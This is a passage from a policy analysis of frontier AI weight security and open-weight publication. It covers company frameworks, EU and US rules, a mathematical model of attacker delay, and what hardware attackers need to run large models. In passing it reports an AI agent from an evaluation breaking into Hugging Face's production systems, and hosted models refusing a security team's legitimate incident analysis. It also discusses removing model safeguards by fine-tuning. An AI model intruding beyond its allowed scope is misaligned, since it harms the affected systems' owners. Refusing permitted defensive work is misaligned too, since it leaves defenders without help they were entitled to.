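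This exception removes only the security requirement. Before any external release, Google must also conclude that its safeguards against misuse have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. That is harder for published weights because, as Google acknowledges, other people may be able to remove the safeguards. The developer in this example would need some other reason to think the risk acceptable, perhaps that equally capable models are already public. Google also makes the assessment itself, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the benefits outweigh the risks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the higher security standard but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

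OpenAI's framework does not explicitly forbid publication, but would make it much harder to justify. Releasing weights is one of the changes that can require OpenAI to reassess a model. If it plans to release them, its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would before judging what the model can do. OpenAI ran tests of this kind on its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. If the model still reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must show that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

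The framework gives three examples of how a company might show this for malicious users. The model might refuse dangerous requests and withstand attempts to bypass the refusals. The company might monitor use and stop offenders in time, or it might give access only to people it trusts. A public download rules out monitoring and trusted access, and fine-tuning removes the refusals. The developer would need a safeguard that still works when attackers have the weights, or it would have to remove the dangerous ability before release.

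Anthropic's policy leads to much the same conclusion without mentioning publication. Read literally, its recommendations concern catastrophes caused through a product or through theft, and a public download is arguably neither. But they also call for restrictions on the model's behaviour, or quick action against misuse, with a strong case that users cannot reliably get round these measures. A publisher could not make that case for this model, nor could it run Anthropic's classifiers on other people's computers. Meta's 2025 framework was the most direct of the four. It barred any release, open or otherwise, of a model at its High threshold until safeguards had reduced the risk.

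So three of the four policies would probably stop this developer, but through their deployment rules rather than by treating publication as a security failure. A hosted product that any customer could easily misuse would fail the same rules. This approach is sensible because the decision depends on what people could do with the model once they have it.

Company policies may treat a model differently if another developer has already published a similar one. Google may then recommend less security, since guarding its own copy would achieve little. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms what the other developer has done, announces the change publicly and finds that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. This last condition is hard to apply to an open-weight release, because one unrestricted download is not obviously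 more protective than another. If a comparison with other developers plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

### The same question for a cyber model

The policies disagree more about cyberattacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step. The 2025 framework requires safeguards for a model at this level even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Publishing such a model's weights would therefore conflict with the framework regardless of which thieves the company's security could stop.

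Google recommends only Security Level 2+ for a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm. It recognises that well-resourced states may want such a model, but thinks the benefits of stronger security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, because defenders can automate their own work and society can adapt after a leak. If that is right, the case against publishing the weights is also weaker, since defenders and society could adapt to a release in the same way. But defenders would have to adapt faster to a release than to a single theft.

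Anthropic's policy contains no cyber threshold, so it does not specify what security a model like Astra would need or whether a developer could publish it. That does not mean Anthropic would publish such a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that the company withheld its Mythos model from general release because of cyber risks.

### European and American rules

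The European Union comes closest to turning these company practices into law. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, issued in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk. A company that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, who roughly match RAND's OC3 attackers.

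Under the Code, a signatory's duty to secure a model ends when the signatory makes the parameters (the weights) publicly available for download or securely deletes them. The Code also exempts models less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

The Code still regulates the decision to publish. A signatory must assess a model's systemic risks before putting it on the European market, and may go ahead only if it finds them acceptable. The AI Act exempts developers of many open-source models from some documentation duties, but not if the models have systemic risk. A developer of the biological model described above would thus no longer have to guard the weights after publishing them, but it should publish them only if it can first defend the risk as acceptable.

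California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased" weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. As with the European cut-off, this requirement no longer applies once the weights are released. SB 53 sets no minimum security level and doesn't specify which tier of attacker the protections must stop. The framework must also cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. But the company sets its own thresholds, so the law alone could not stop a developer from publishing weights if its framework permits it.

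Companies are already writing documents to satisfy both SB 53 and the European Code. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the two, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, governments have so far mostly enforced transparency for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse and left the technical measures to developers.

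The US federal government briefly went further for closed models. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule covering closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of these models to many countries. The rule did not restrict published weights of any size, and it exempted closed models less capable than the best published one. The department reasoned that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

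Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called on the government to encourage open-weight models, on the grounds that they benefit start-ups, universities and organisations with sensitive data, and that American open models might become a global standard. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release. It also called for federal agencies to help American developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders, and to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. The administration evidently saw no conflict between helping a company keep its weights secret and encouraging it to publish them.

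Under both the European exemption and the January 2025 rule, a developer must guard a private model only while it is at least as capable as the best model anyone can download. One company's release can therefore end its competitors' duties. Suppose that three private models score 60, 70 and 80 on some measure and the best published model scores 50. Developers must protect all three. If another company publishes a model that scores 75, they must protect only the one that scores 80.

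This exemption is reasonable up to a point, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one available for free. It is less reasonable when models have different strengths. A private model that scores lower overall might still be better at biology, so the exemption makes sense only if the comparison covers that ability.

### Why a duty to guard weights can end with publication

The best defence of these rules is that security protects a decision the developer has not yet made. Before publication, a company may still be testing its model, warning the people who will have to defend against it, or deciding never to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If somebody had stolen and published the weights during that time, the delay would have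 achieved nothing. Once a company publishes a model itself, it has made its decision, and this defence no longer applies.

A drug regulator may require a company to keep an untested drug locked up and later allow shops to sell it to anyone. These rules are consistent because, before approving sales, the regulator considers whether the public should have the drug, a question the storage rule was never meant to settle. Similarly, a legislator can have one rule against stealing a model and another for releasing it, and the release rule can take account of benefits that a ranking of potential thieves leaves out.

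The charge of inconsistency has force where the approval for release is weak or missing, as it is in several of these regimes. The European Code requires a risk assessment, but the developer carries it out and initially decides what risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires the developer to follow a framework it has written for itself. The 2025 export rule had no test for publication, so a company could have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to put them on a website that the customer could visit.

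A rule that requires security but sets no test for releases can also encourage developers to publish models they have not adequately secured. Suppose the law requires SL3 protection for a model and its developer has reached only SL2. The developer can pay for better security, delete the weights or publish them. If publication ends the duty, it may be the cheapest way to comply, even though it gives the model to every attacker the law was supposed to keep out. Few companies would give away a valuable model only to save on security, but a company that already plans to publish in six months has less reason to build protection it will soon not need.

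To close this gap, legislators would have to regulate the release itself and say when a model is too dangerous to publish; extending the security duty past publication would not be enough. Government bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting the publication of frontier models is among the strongest safeguards available. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that there is no clear mechanism for deciding when to use this safeguard, and that doing so would require more confidence in safety test results than existing methods can give.

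## The reply that strong attackers would get the model anyway

A test for releases would have to compare what attackers can do after publication with what they could have done by the same date without it. The difference may be small for the most capable attackers. An intelligence agency that would have stolen the model within three months gets it at most three months earlier, while a hospital's security team may get a model it would not otherwise have had for years. According to this reply, withholding the weights delays only people who have no other way to get the capability, including many who defend computer systems against attack.

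Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, gave an early public version of this reply in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (excerpted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*). He wrote that America's adversaries are great at espionage, that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy", and that most technology companies are far from working in a way that would make theft harder. He concluded that closing American models would disadvantage smaller organisations and American allies without keeping the models from China.

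In August 2026 Zuckerberg emphasized a different argument. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, and that Zuckerberg argued the United States should aim to have the best open models in the world rather than restrict foreign ones. This argument does not depend on espionage. The Chinese state has less reason to steal American models when Chinese companies can build and publish models close to the best of them.

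### Commey's model of delay

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns the reply into a mathematical model. A laboratory has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and must choose how to release it. The analysis covers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, will look for a substitute if they can't get the original. Opportunistic attackers act only when access is cheap and easy. Distributed defenders are the many independent organisations and software maintainers who would use the model for protection.

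A substitute is anything good enough for the task, whether the group steals it, distils it, develops it, buys access through an intermediary or downloads another developer's release. Commey assumes that the wait for one follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of getting one in the next month is the same however long the group has waited. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). When a group has several independent routes, its total rate is the sum of their rates.

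For illustration, he assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. He says the available evidence doesn't establish either rate.

Proposition 1 concerns how long each group has the capability while the laboratory withholds the model. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ, so a year of access counts for less the later it comes. A group has a substitute for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of discounted future time, where λ is the rate at which the group finds one. At his illustrative discount rate of 0.35, this share is 73 percent for the adversaries and 67 percent for the defenders. Withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

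Policymakers often care about a particular date instead. Proposition 2 gives the capability that publication adds for each group by that date. Publication raises the group's chance of access from 1 − e^(−λ*t*) to 1, so it adds *q*e^(−λ*t*), where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. The table below sets *q* to 1 for every group.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within one year | Added by publication, after one year | Added by publication, after two years |
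|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Distributed defenders | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |

Publication adds more for the defenders than for the sophisticated adversaries, as we would expect if the reply is right. If the model is slightly more useful for attack than for defence, as Commey assumes elsewhere in the paper (*q* of 1.10 against 0.95), the one-year figures move closer together, to 0.43 and 0.47. With a large enough difference in usefulness, publication would add more for the adversaries.

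But opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have had almost nothing, gain the most. Their gain also lasts longest, because the other two groups would have caught up over time. Anyone who uses Proposition 2 to defend publication has to accept the table's result for opportunistic attackers as well as its results for the other two groups.

### Two assumptions that decide who gains

Publication helps defenders much only if they would otherwise be slow to find a substitute. A defender who can buy hosted access to the model may not have to wait. In an example from Commey, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and adversaries at a rate of 0.2, so after one year publication adds 0.82 of the capability for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders. The reply is therefore strongest when the developer keeps a model entirely to itself, or when the hosted version refuses legitimate security work.

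Hugging Face ran into such refusals in July 2026, after an AI agent from an OpenAI evaluation broke into its production systems. Commey recounts that its response team first asked models behind commercial APIs to analyse the intrusion, but they refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events with GLM 5.2, a published model that it ran itself, which also kept the evidence inside the company. Hosted models can therefore fail defenders who are responding to an attack, though one incident doesn't show how often. It also doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the best models, since a model that was already public was enough here.

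The calculation also assumes that each group finds its substitute independently. This is reasonable for theft but much less reasonable for another developer's open release, which reaches everyone on the same day. Suppose that 0.75 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 comes from the prospect of such a release and only 0.20 from theft and other private routes. Opportunistic attackers would then also get a substitute at a rate of 0.75, so after one year publication would add about 0.47 of the capability for them instead of nearly all of it.

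So it matters whether strong attackers would steal the model or download a rival's equivalent. If they would steal it, weak attackers would still lack access, and publication would give weak attackers a great deal. If they would download a rival's model, everyone else could too, and withholding would achieve little against any tier of attacker once that model was released. The likely timing of that release depends on the open-weight lag, the time a downloadable model takes to match a closed one.

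### When publication beats control

Access is only part of the decision, because someone also has to weigh harms against benefits. In Proposition 3, Commey does this for a simplified case in which harm rises in proportion to the adversaries' capability. Let *S* be the total harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. Let θ be the net loss from publication if these adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by *S*. Publication is better than controlled access when

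λ/(λ + ρ) > θ,

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The left side is the share of *S* that would happen even if the laboratory withheld the model. Solving for λ gives a threshold of ρθ/(1 − θ). With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so publication is better if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute in less than about 2.9 years on average. If θ is 0.8, they would have to find one in less than about 8.6 months.

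The threshold doesn't always exist. If θ is 1 or more, publication is worse however quickly strong attackers find substitutes, because the loss comes from other sources, such as misuse by weak attackers or irreversible damage. If θ is zero or less, publication is better even when strong attackers have no other route.

In the limiting case, a state already has an adequate substitute, so withholding the model doesn't affect that state and Commey drops the state from the comparison. Publication is then better if its yearly benefits, minus the yearly harm from added opportunistic misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time, irreversible loss from release. The benefits include the harm that defenders prevent by using the model.

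His illustrative values show that this may do little to settle whether to publish. For weights released with safeguards, opportunistic misuse adds about 0.21 of harm a year in his arbitrary units of welfare, the irreversible loss is equivalent to another 0.13, and benefits other than defence come to 0.26. Publication is still worse than withholding the weights unless defenders use the model to prevent more than about 0.08 of harm a year. So people who agree that the state already has the capability may still disagree about publication because of what weak attackers would do.

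Commey also uses a fuller version of the model to compare four policies. Across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, the best policy is immediate publication with safeguards in 43.6 percent, a period of access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent, and immediate publication with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent.

These percentages depend on which values Commey decided to include, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access wins in 7.7 percent of combinations when he narrows the ranges and 32.3 percent when he widens them. How much each assumption changes the result is more informative. Controlled access wins in 25.3 percent of combinations in the quarter where adversaries find substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9 percent in the quarter where they find them fastest. Its share rises from 2.5 percent in the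 quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Over the ranges he chose, misuse by weak attackers therefore affects the choice more than how quickly adversaries find substitutes, which is the reply's focus.

### Marginal access for RAND's five tiers

Commey's sophisticated adversaries span several of RAND's tiers, from criminal syndicates to leading states, and their chances of stealing a well-guarded model differ greatly. Marginal access is the access that publication gives an attacker beyond what the attacker would have had by the same date anyway. Suppose an attacker from each tier spends a year trying to steal a model, and theft is the only way to get it besides publication. An attacker whose chance of success is *p* then has a marginal access of 1 − *p* after that year.

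The chances in this table are made up. They fit RAND's definitions, under which SL2 likely stops most OC2 operations and SL4 most OC4 operations, but no one has measured the real chances.

| Tier | Chance of theft at SL2 | Marginal access at SL2 | Chance of theft at SL4 | Marginal access at SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | 1% | 0.99 | 0% | 1.00 |
| OC2, lone professional | 10% | 0.90 | 1% | 0.99 |
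| OC3, syndicate or insider | 50% | 0.50 | 5% | 0.95 |
| OC4, standard state operation | 85% | 0.15 | 20% | 0.80 |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 98% | 0.02 | 70% | 0.30 |

In the argument against publication, giving the model to each of the five attacker tiers counts as a defeat, but publication adds much more access for some tiers than for others. It adds the most for the tiers that the developer was actually keeping out. Publishing a model guarded at SL2 gives an OC5 attacker almost nothing, since it would nearly always have stolen the weights, but gives an amateur practically everything.

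A developer with better security therefore gives away more when it publishes. Moving from SL2 to SL4 hardly changes the marginal access that publication gives amateurs and lone professionals, whom SL2 already excluded. But it raises the figure for an OC4 attacker from 0.15 to 0.80 and for an OC3 attacker from 0.50 to 0.95. So a company that has spent heavily on keeping out intelligence agencies can't say that those agencies would have had the model anyway, unless they could have obtained it without stealing it.

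On the same figures, raising laboratory security from SL2 to SL4 can reverse the answer given by Proposition 3. At SL2, the state's 85 percent yearly chance of theft corresponds to a rate of about 1.90. This is above the threshold of 0.35 from the first calculation above, so publication is better. At SL4, the chance is 20 percent and the rate about 0.22, which is below the threshold, so controlled access is better. Commey therefore also treats laboratory security as something policymakers can change.

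The effect of good security weakens over time but doesn't disappear. If an OC4 attacker has a 20 percent chance of stealing the model each year, and each year's attempt is independent, its marginal access falls from 0.80 after one year to 0.51 after three. For an OC2 attacker with a 1 percent chance each year, marginal access is still 0.97 after three years.

This reply can reward a developer for guarding its weights badly, because poor security makes theft by strong attackers more likely and so makes publication look less harmful. If theft is likely, that is relevant to deciding whether to publish today, but it is a poor excuse for a developer that could have afforded better security. A regulator should estimate marginal access twice, once with the security the company has and once with the security it could reasonably have had.

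Companies are not neutral judges of this either. Commey observes that a company selling hosted access earns revenue from controlling the model whether or not that control delays any attacker, and that a company publishing its model may establish a technical standard or undercut a competitor while other people bear the harm from misuse. Meta acknowledged that wide adoption of its Llama models would benefit the company.

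### The record of thefts and leaks

The real value of *p* is hard to find out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, when its coverage ends.

The Meta leak that RAND cites, and the arguable Mistral leak, are consistent with this finding if a leak doesn't count as theft. They also offer little support for the claim that strong attackers in particular would get the model anyway, since a public leak helps amateurs as well as states.

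There is better evidence that insiders can take valuable secrets out of AI companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes how an engineer named Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors charged him with seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

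In another case, the AI company xAI alleges that a researcher copied trade secrets onto his own devices and resigned three days later to join OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports that xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, after the researcher had resigned, in a routine review of its security logs.

Neither case is described as a theft of weights, and the difference matters because an employee can carry away documents a few pages at a time, whereas the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. But both men had the kind of access that RAND places at OC3, and if the xAI allegation is true, neither employer stopped the copying as it happened. A developer that believes it must keep its model from criminals should be more worried by this than reassured by the absence of a confirmed weight theft.

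The absence of confirmed thefts is especially weak evidence about states, whose best-resourced attacks rarely become public, according to RAND's experts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there was a 30 percent chance that some state had stolen a model, and that the public would have heard of such a theft only one time in ten. Hearing nothing should then lower our estimate from 30 to about 28 percent. If the public would have heard half the time, it should lower our estimate to about 18 percent. A clean public record is therefore better evidence about amateurs and criminals, who are more likely to boast about, sell or publish what they take.

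### How well laboratories guard their weights

Zuckerberg's claim was partly about security at technology companies, and the public evidence on that is largely promises and general expert opinion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment about security. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and mentions an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

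Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most developers of leading models might already be taking the measures in the lower levels of their scale for research secrets, since these are close to ordinary good industry practice. This is a cautious guess about developers as a group, and it doesn't establish the level of any one company. A company's commitment to reach SL3 also doesn't show that it has done so.

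Experts are more pessimistic about the strongest attackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security and proposes enforcing this protection in hardware. RAND points out that a leading state pays much less for an attack than the usual estimates imply, because it has already bought the tools and can reuse them. Intruders have got into US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security.

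Stealing a large model can nonetheless be harder than the image of a thumb drive suggests. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. An insider with physical access could carry that on a portable drive. A remote thief would have to send it across a network, and RAND assumes that the growing size of leading models makes copying easier to detect or prevent.

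If the hardware limit on outgoing data at SL4 were 100 kilobytes a second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 231 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such a limit extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

So Zuckerberg was probably right that leading states could steal many companies' models in 2024, but he went too far if he meant that companies could do nothing about it. In terms of the invented example, the evidence supports a high chance of theft by OC5 attackers at any security level a company has reached so far. We can infer much less from it about OC4 attackers, and it gives no reason to think that amateurs or lone professionals would have obtained the weights.

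### Distillation and independent development

An attacker who can't steal the weights may be able to copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This needs only hosted access, so a company that sells access to a closed model is still at least partly exposed. RAND lists distillation among its attack vectors, but its experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were. One of RAND's SL3 measures limits how many outputs a customer can get with the same credentials, but an attacker with many accounts may be able to avoid that limit.

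Accusations of distillation, like those against Chinese laboratories in July 2026, matter to this reply because the accusers also want to keep advanced AI from China and evidently think that keeping the weights private has not been enough. The accusations don't establish how much the copies gained from the originals.

Distillation may transfer a dangerous ability less well than a harmless one. If the provider's filters block detailed answers about pathogens, the copying laboratory gets few such answers to train on, and its model may remain weak there. A successful distillation campaign is therefore evidence that the laboratory has a general substitute for the original model, but someone still has to test whether the copy has the dangerous ability.

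Strong competitors can also build their own models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. DeepSeek put the computing cost of its final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, and analysts estimate that the company has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. A state or a large company could realistically build a model this way, but an OC1 attacker with $1,000 could not. Such an attacker would gain access to a competitor's model if the competitor published it, as DeepSeek did in January 2025 with R1 and six smaller models distilled from it.

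### A state that could steal the model

The reply needs a stronger premise than "a state could steal it", because the claim about marginal access requires that the state has the model or would have had it by the date in question. A state may be able to mount 100 operations a year and still target a weapons programme or a foreign ministry rather than an AI company. In Commey's model too, adversaries try harder when they value access more. If good models are already free to download, the state may decide that a slightly better one isn't worth the risk of exposure.

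Delay can be useful even when theft is nearly certain. If a state takes nine months to steal a model, the developer may have used that time to warn software makers about flaws the model can find. Proposition 2 includes this benefit only if it is evaluated at an early enough date. At the illustrative adversary rate, publication adds 0.79 of the capability for sophisticated adversaries after three months, but 0.39 after a year. Arguing for publication on a two-year horizon therefore assumes that the first year matters little.

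Even a successful theft gives the model only to the thief. If China has a stolen copy, publishing the weights would give China almost no additional access, but it would give North Korea, or a criminal syndicate in a third country, as much new access as if the theft had never happened. If the thief published the weights, the developer could recognise its own model, which would expose the theft and probably lead to much tighter security against the next attempt. The chance that a thief shares the model therefore needs to be estimated separately from the chance of theft.

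A developer that discovers such a theft would have good reason to help the people the thief might attack. It could begin by giving them hosted access to the model, with fewer refusals for verified security work. This would not give the weights to attackers who still lacked them.

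## The reply that downloading a model is not the same as using it

Some people reply that the argument from attacker tiers confuses having a model with being able to use it. The largest published models need hardware that costs more than most amateurs can spend, and setting it up takes some skill, so an OC1 attacker who downloads the weights may be unable to use them.

In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's availability from access to it. A model is available once its developer has released it, but people have access only if they also have the computing power, technical skill and documentation to use it. High running costs can deter malicious users, but they also exclude researchers and others with small budgets.

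Commey allows for the same gap in his model of delay. A group can start using the capability when it finds a substitute or when it gets the published model working, whichever comes first. But he applies this delay only to sophisticated adversaries and defenders. In his model, opportunistic attackers start misusing the capability on the day of release, so his results don't show how much the need for hardware would delay the people this reply is mostly about.

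### The hardware a published model needs

Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its weights belong to separate blocks called experts. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, so about 104 billion weights take part in calculating each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to stay loaded.

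K3 stores most of its weights in four bits each, and the whole file takes up about 1.56 terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a GPU widely used to run AI models, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20 H100s just to hold the model.

K3 can run on a single machine with eight GPUs, although Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators. Six days before the weights came out, Hyperstack's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from a GPU rental company, reported that recommendation and wrongly concluded that eight Nvidia GPUs would not be enough. On the day of release, *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of the free model-running software vLLM, gave a single command for running K3 on eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs or eight of AMD's MI355X. vLLM's developers say the model barely fits on the Nvidia machine. With the slightly older B200, it needs at least 16 GPUs. AMD (2026) loaded K3 onto eight of its own GPUs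 and had it answer 1,319 test questions in mathematics, but made no claims about speed.

The smallest workable setup was therefore an eighth of the recommended size. A company with thousands of customers may well want 64 accelerators, but an attacker needs only enough to run the model for their own use.

In April 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated the hardware needed to run an open-weight equivalent. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed that such a model might have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 H100s, at roughly $10,000 a day, but warned readers not to treat these numbers as facts. He concluded that far fewer people could obtain such hardware than could download the file, so the model would strengthen the best attackers without giving every teenager a dangerous weapon.

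Lambert's estimate allows about one byte of memory per weight. If the developer stored the weights in four bits each, as Moonshot did, they would fit on 50 H100s, plus a few more for working memory. That is still far more hardware than a hobbyist owns.

The reply hardly applies to smaller models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. The larger version runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs only 16 gigabytes, which some gaming computers have.

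Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also limit the reply to the largest models. They write that the cheaper a model is to run, the less effort it takes to misuse it. But serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they think the risk from these models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The framework comes from Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI has an interest in this conclusion because it publishes large models itself, although the framework also gives reasons to doubt the conclusion.

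### What one attacker would need for a week

Lambert's figures imply that renting an H100 costs about $100 a day. The table below applies that price to several models, but it is only a rough guide because newer chips usually cost more to rent and prices vary between suppliers. The last column uses the budget RAND assigns each tier for an operation to steal a model as a measure of what that tier can afford.

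| Model | Accelerators | Rent for a week | Lowest tier that can afford it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, larger version | 1 | $700 | OC1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, at eight bits per weight | 8 | $5,600 | OC2 |
| Kimi K3, small setup | 16 | $11,200 | OC3 |
| Kimi K3, recommended setup | 64 | $44,800 | OC3 |
| Lambert's hypothetical model | 100 | $70,000 | OC3 |

An OC3 group with $1 million could run even Lambert's hypothetical model for 100 days, so hardware costs can't keep out criminal syndicates or anyone above them. They keep out at most the bottom two tiers, OC1 and OC2, and for K3 they only just keep out OC2.

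Suppose an amateur with $1,000 wants to run K3 privately for a week. He first has to download it, which is free. The download takes about 35 hours at 100 megabits a second, and the file fits on a two-terabyte drive.

He then needs somewhere to run it. Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an Nvidia H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, at about $32,000 in early 2025. Sixteen of them would cost more than half a million dollars, not counting the servers. Renting them costs about $1,600 a day at Lambert's price, so his money would run out after 15 hours. An OC2 attacker with $10,000 could keep going for about six days. Both would also need an account with a cloud company, which might turn them away or close the account.

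The next step is to get the model working. vLLM supplies ready-made software packages for this, and its online recipe for K3, which it rates "hard", includes a setup with two machines of H200s. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced a second free program for running the model and a tool for training it further, both ready on release day. Someone who has managed servers before could probably follow the instructions. A complete beginner might fail, or spend most of his 15 hours on error messages.

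He may also have to remove the model's safeguards, though this seems unnecessary for hacking with K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, reports that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. A model that refused would give him more trouble, because removing its safeguards by fine-tuning can take much more memory than running it. Solaiman and colleagues give 3.25 terabytes as the memory needed to fully fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B, about four times the size of the model. Methods that train only a small number of additional weights need less, and he could also wait for somebody else to do the work and share the result.

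Lack of money is therefore the only barrier that reliably stops this attacker. Lack of skill may stop him too, but every published recipe and modified copy of the model makes that less likely.

### Paying by the token

The amateur can avoid the rental bill by letting someone else run the model. Once the weights are public, other companies can host K3 too. NVIDIA (2026), for example, has offered it as a trial service since August. Customers of such services usually pay for the tokens they use.

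Paying per token is much cheaper for one person. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. On 16 of Nvidia's newer GPUs, vLLM produced 118 tokens a second for a single user without special acceleration. A week of continuous output at that speed is about 71 million tokens. At the listed price, that output would cost about $1,070, plus the charge for input, which is roughly a tenth of the rent for the small setup.

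The best figures on what attackers might pay come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. It compared the cost of runs on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model tries to break into without human help. A run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, both closed models. AISI estimated $46 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for 11 runs with either Opus model, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

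These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models, so it warns that real computing costs may differ. On AISI's main range, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as an Anthropic model weaker than Opus 4.5, so its low price partly reflects its lower capability. The ranges also had no active defenders, which a well-protected company would have.

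AISI made a fairer comparison using shorter tasks that both models in a pair always solved, so neither model could look cheaper because it had failed. In the first pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the second, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much. But the comparison leaves out the harder tasks, on which an attacker might need the better model.

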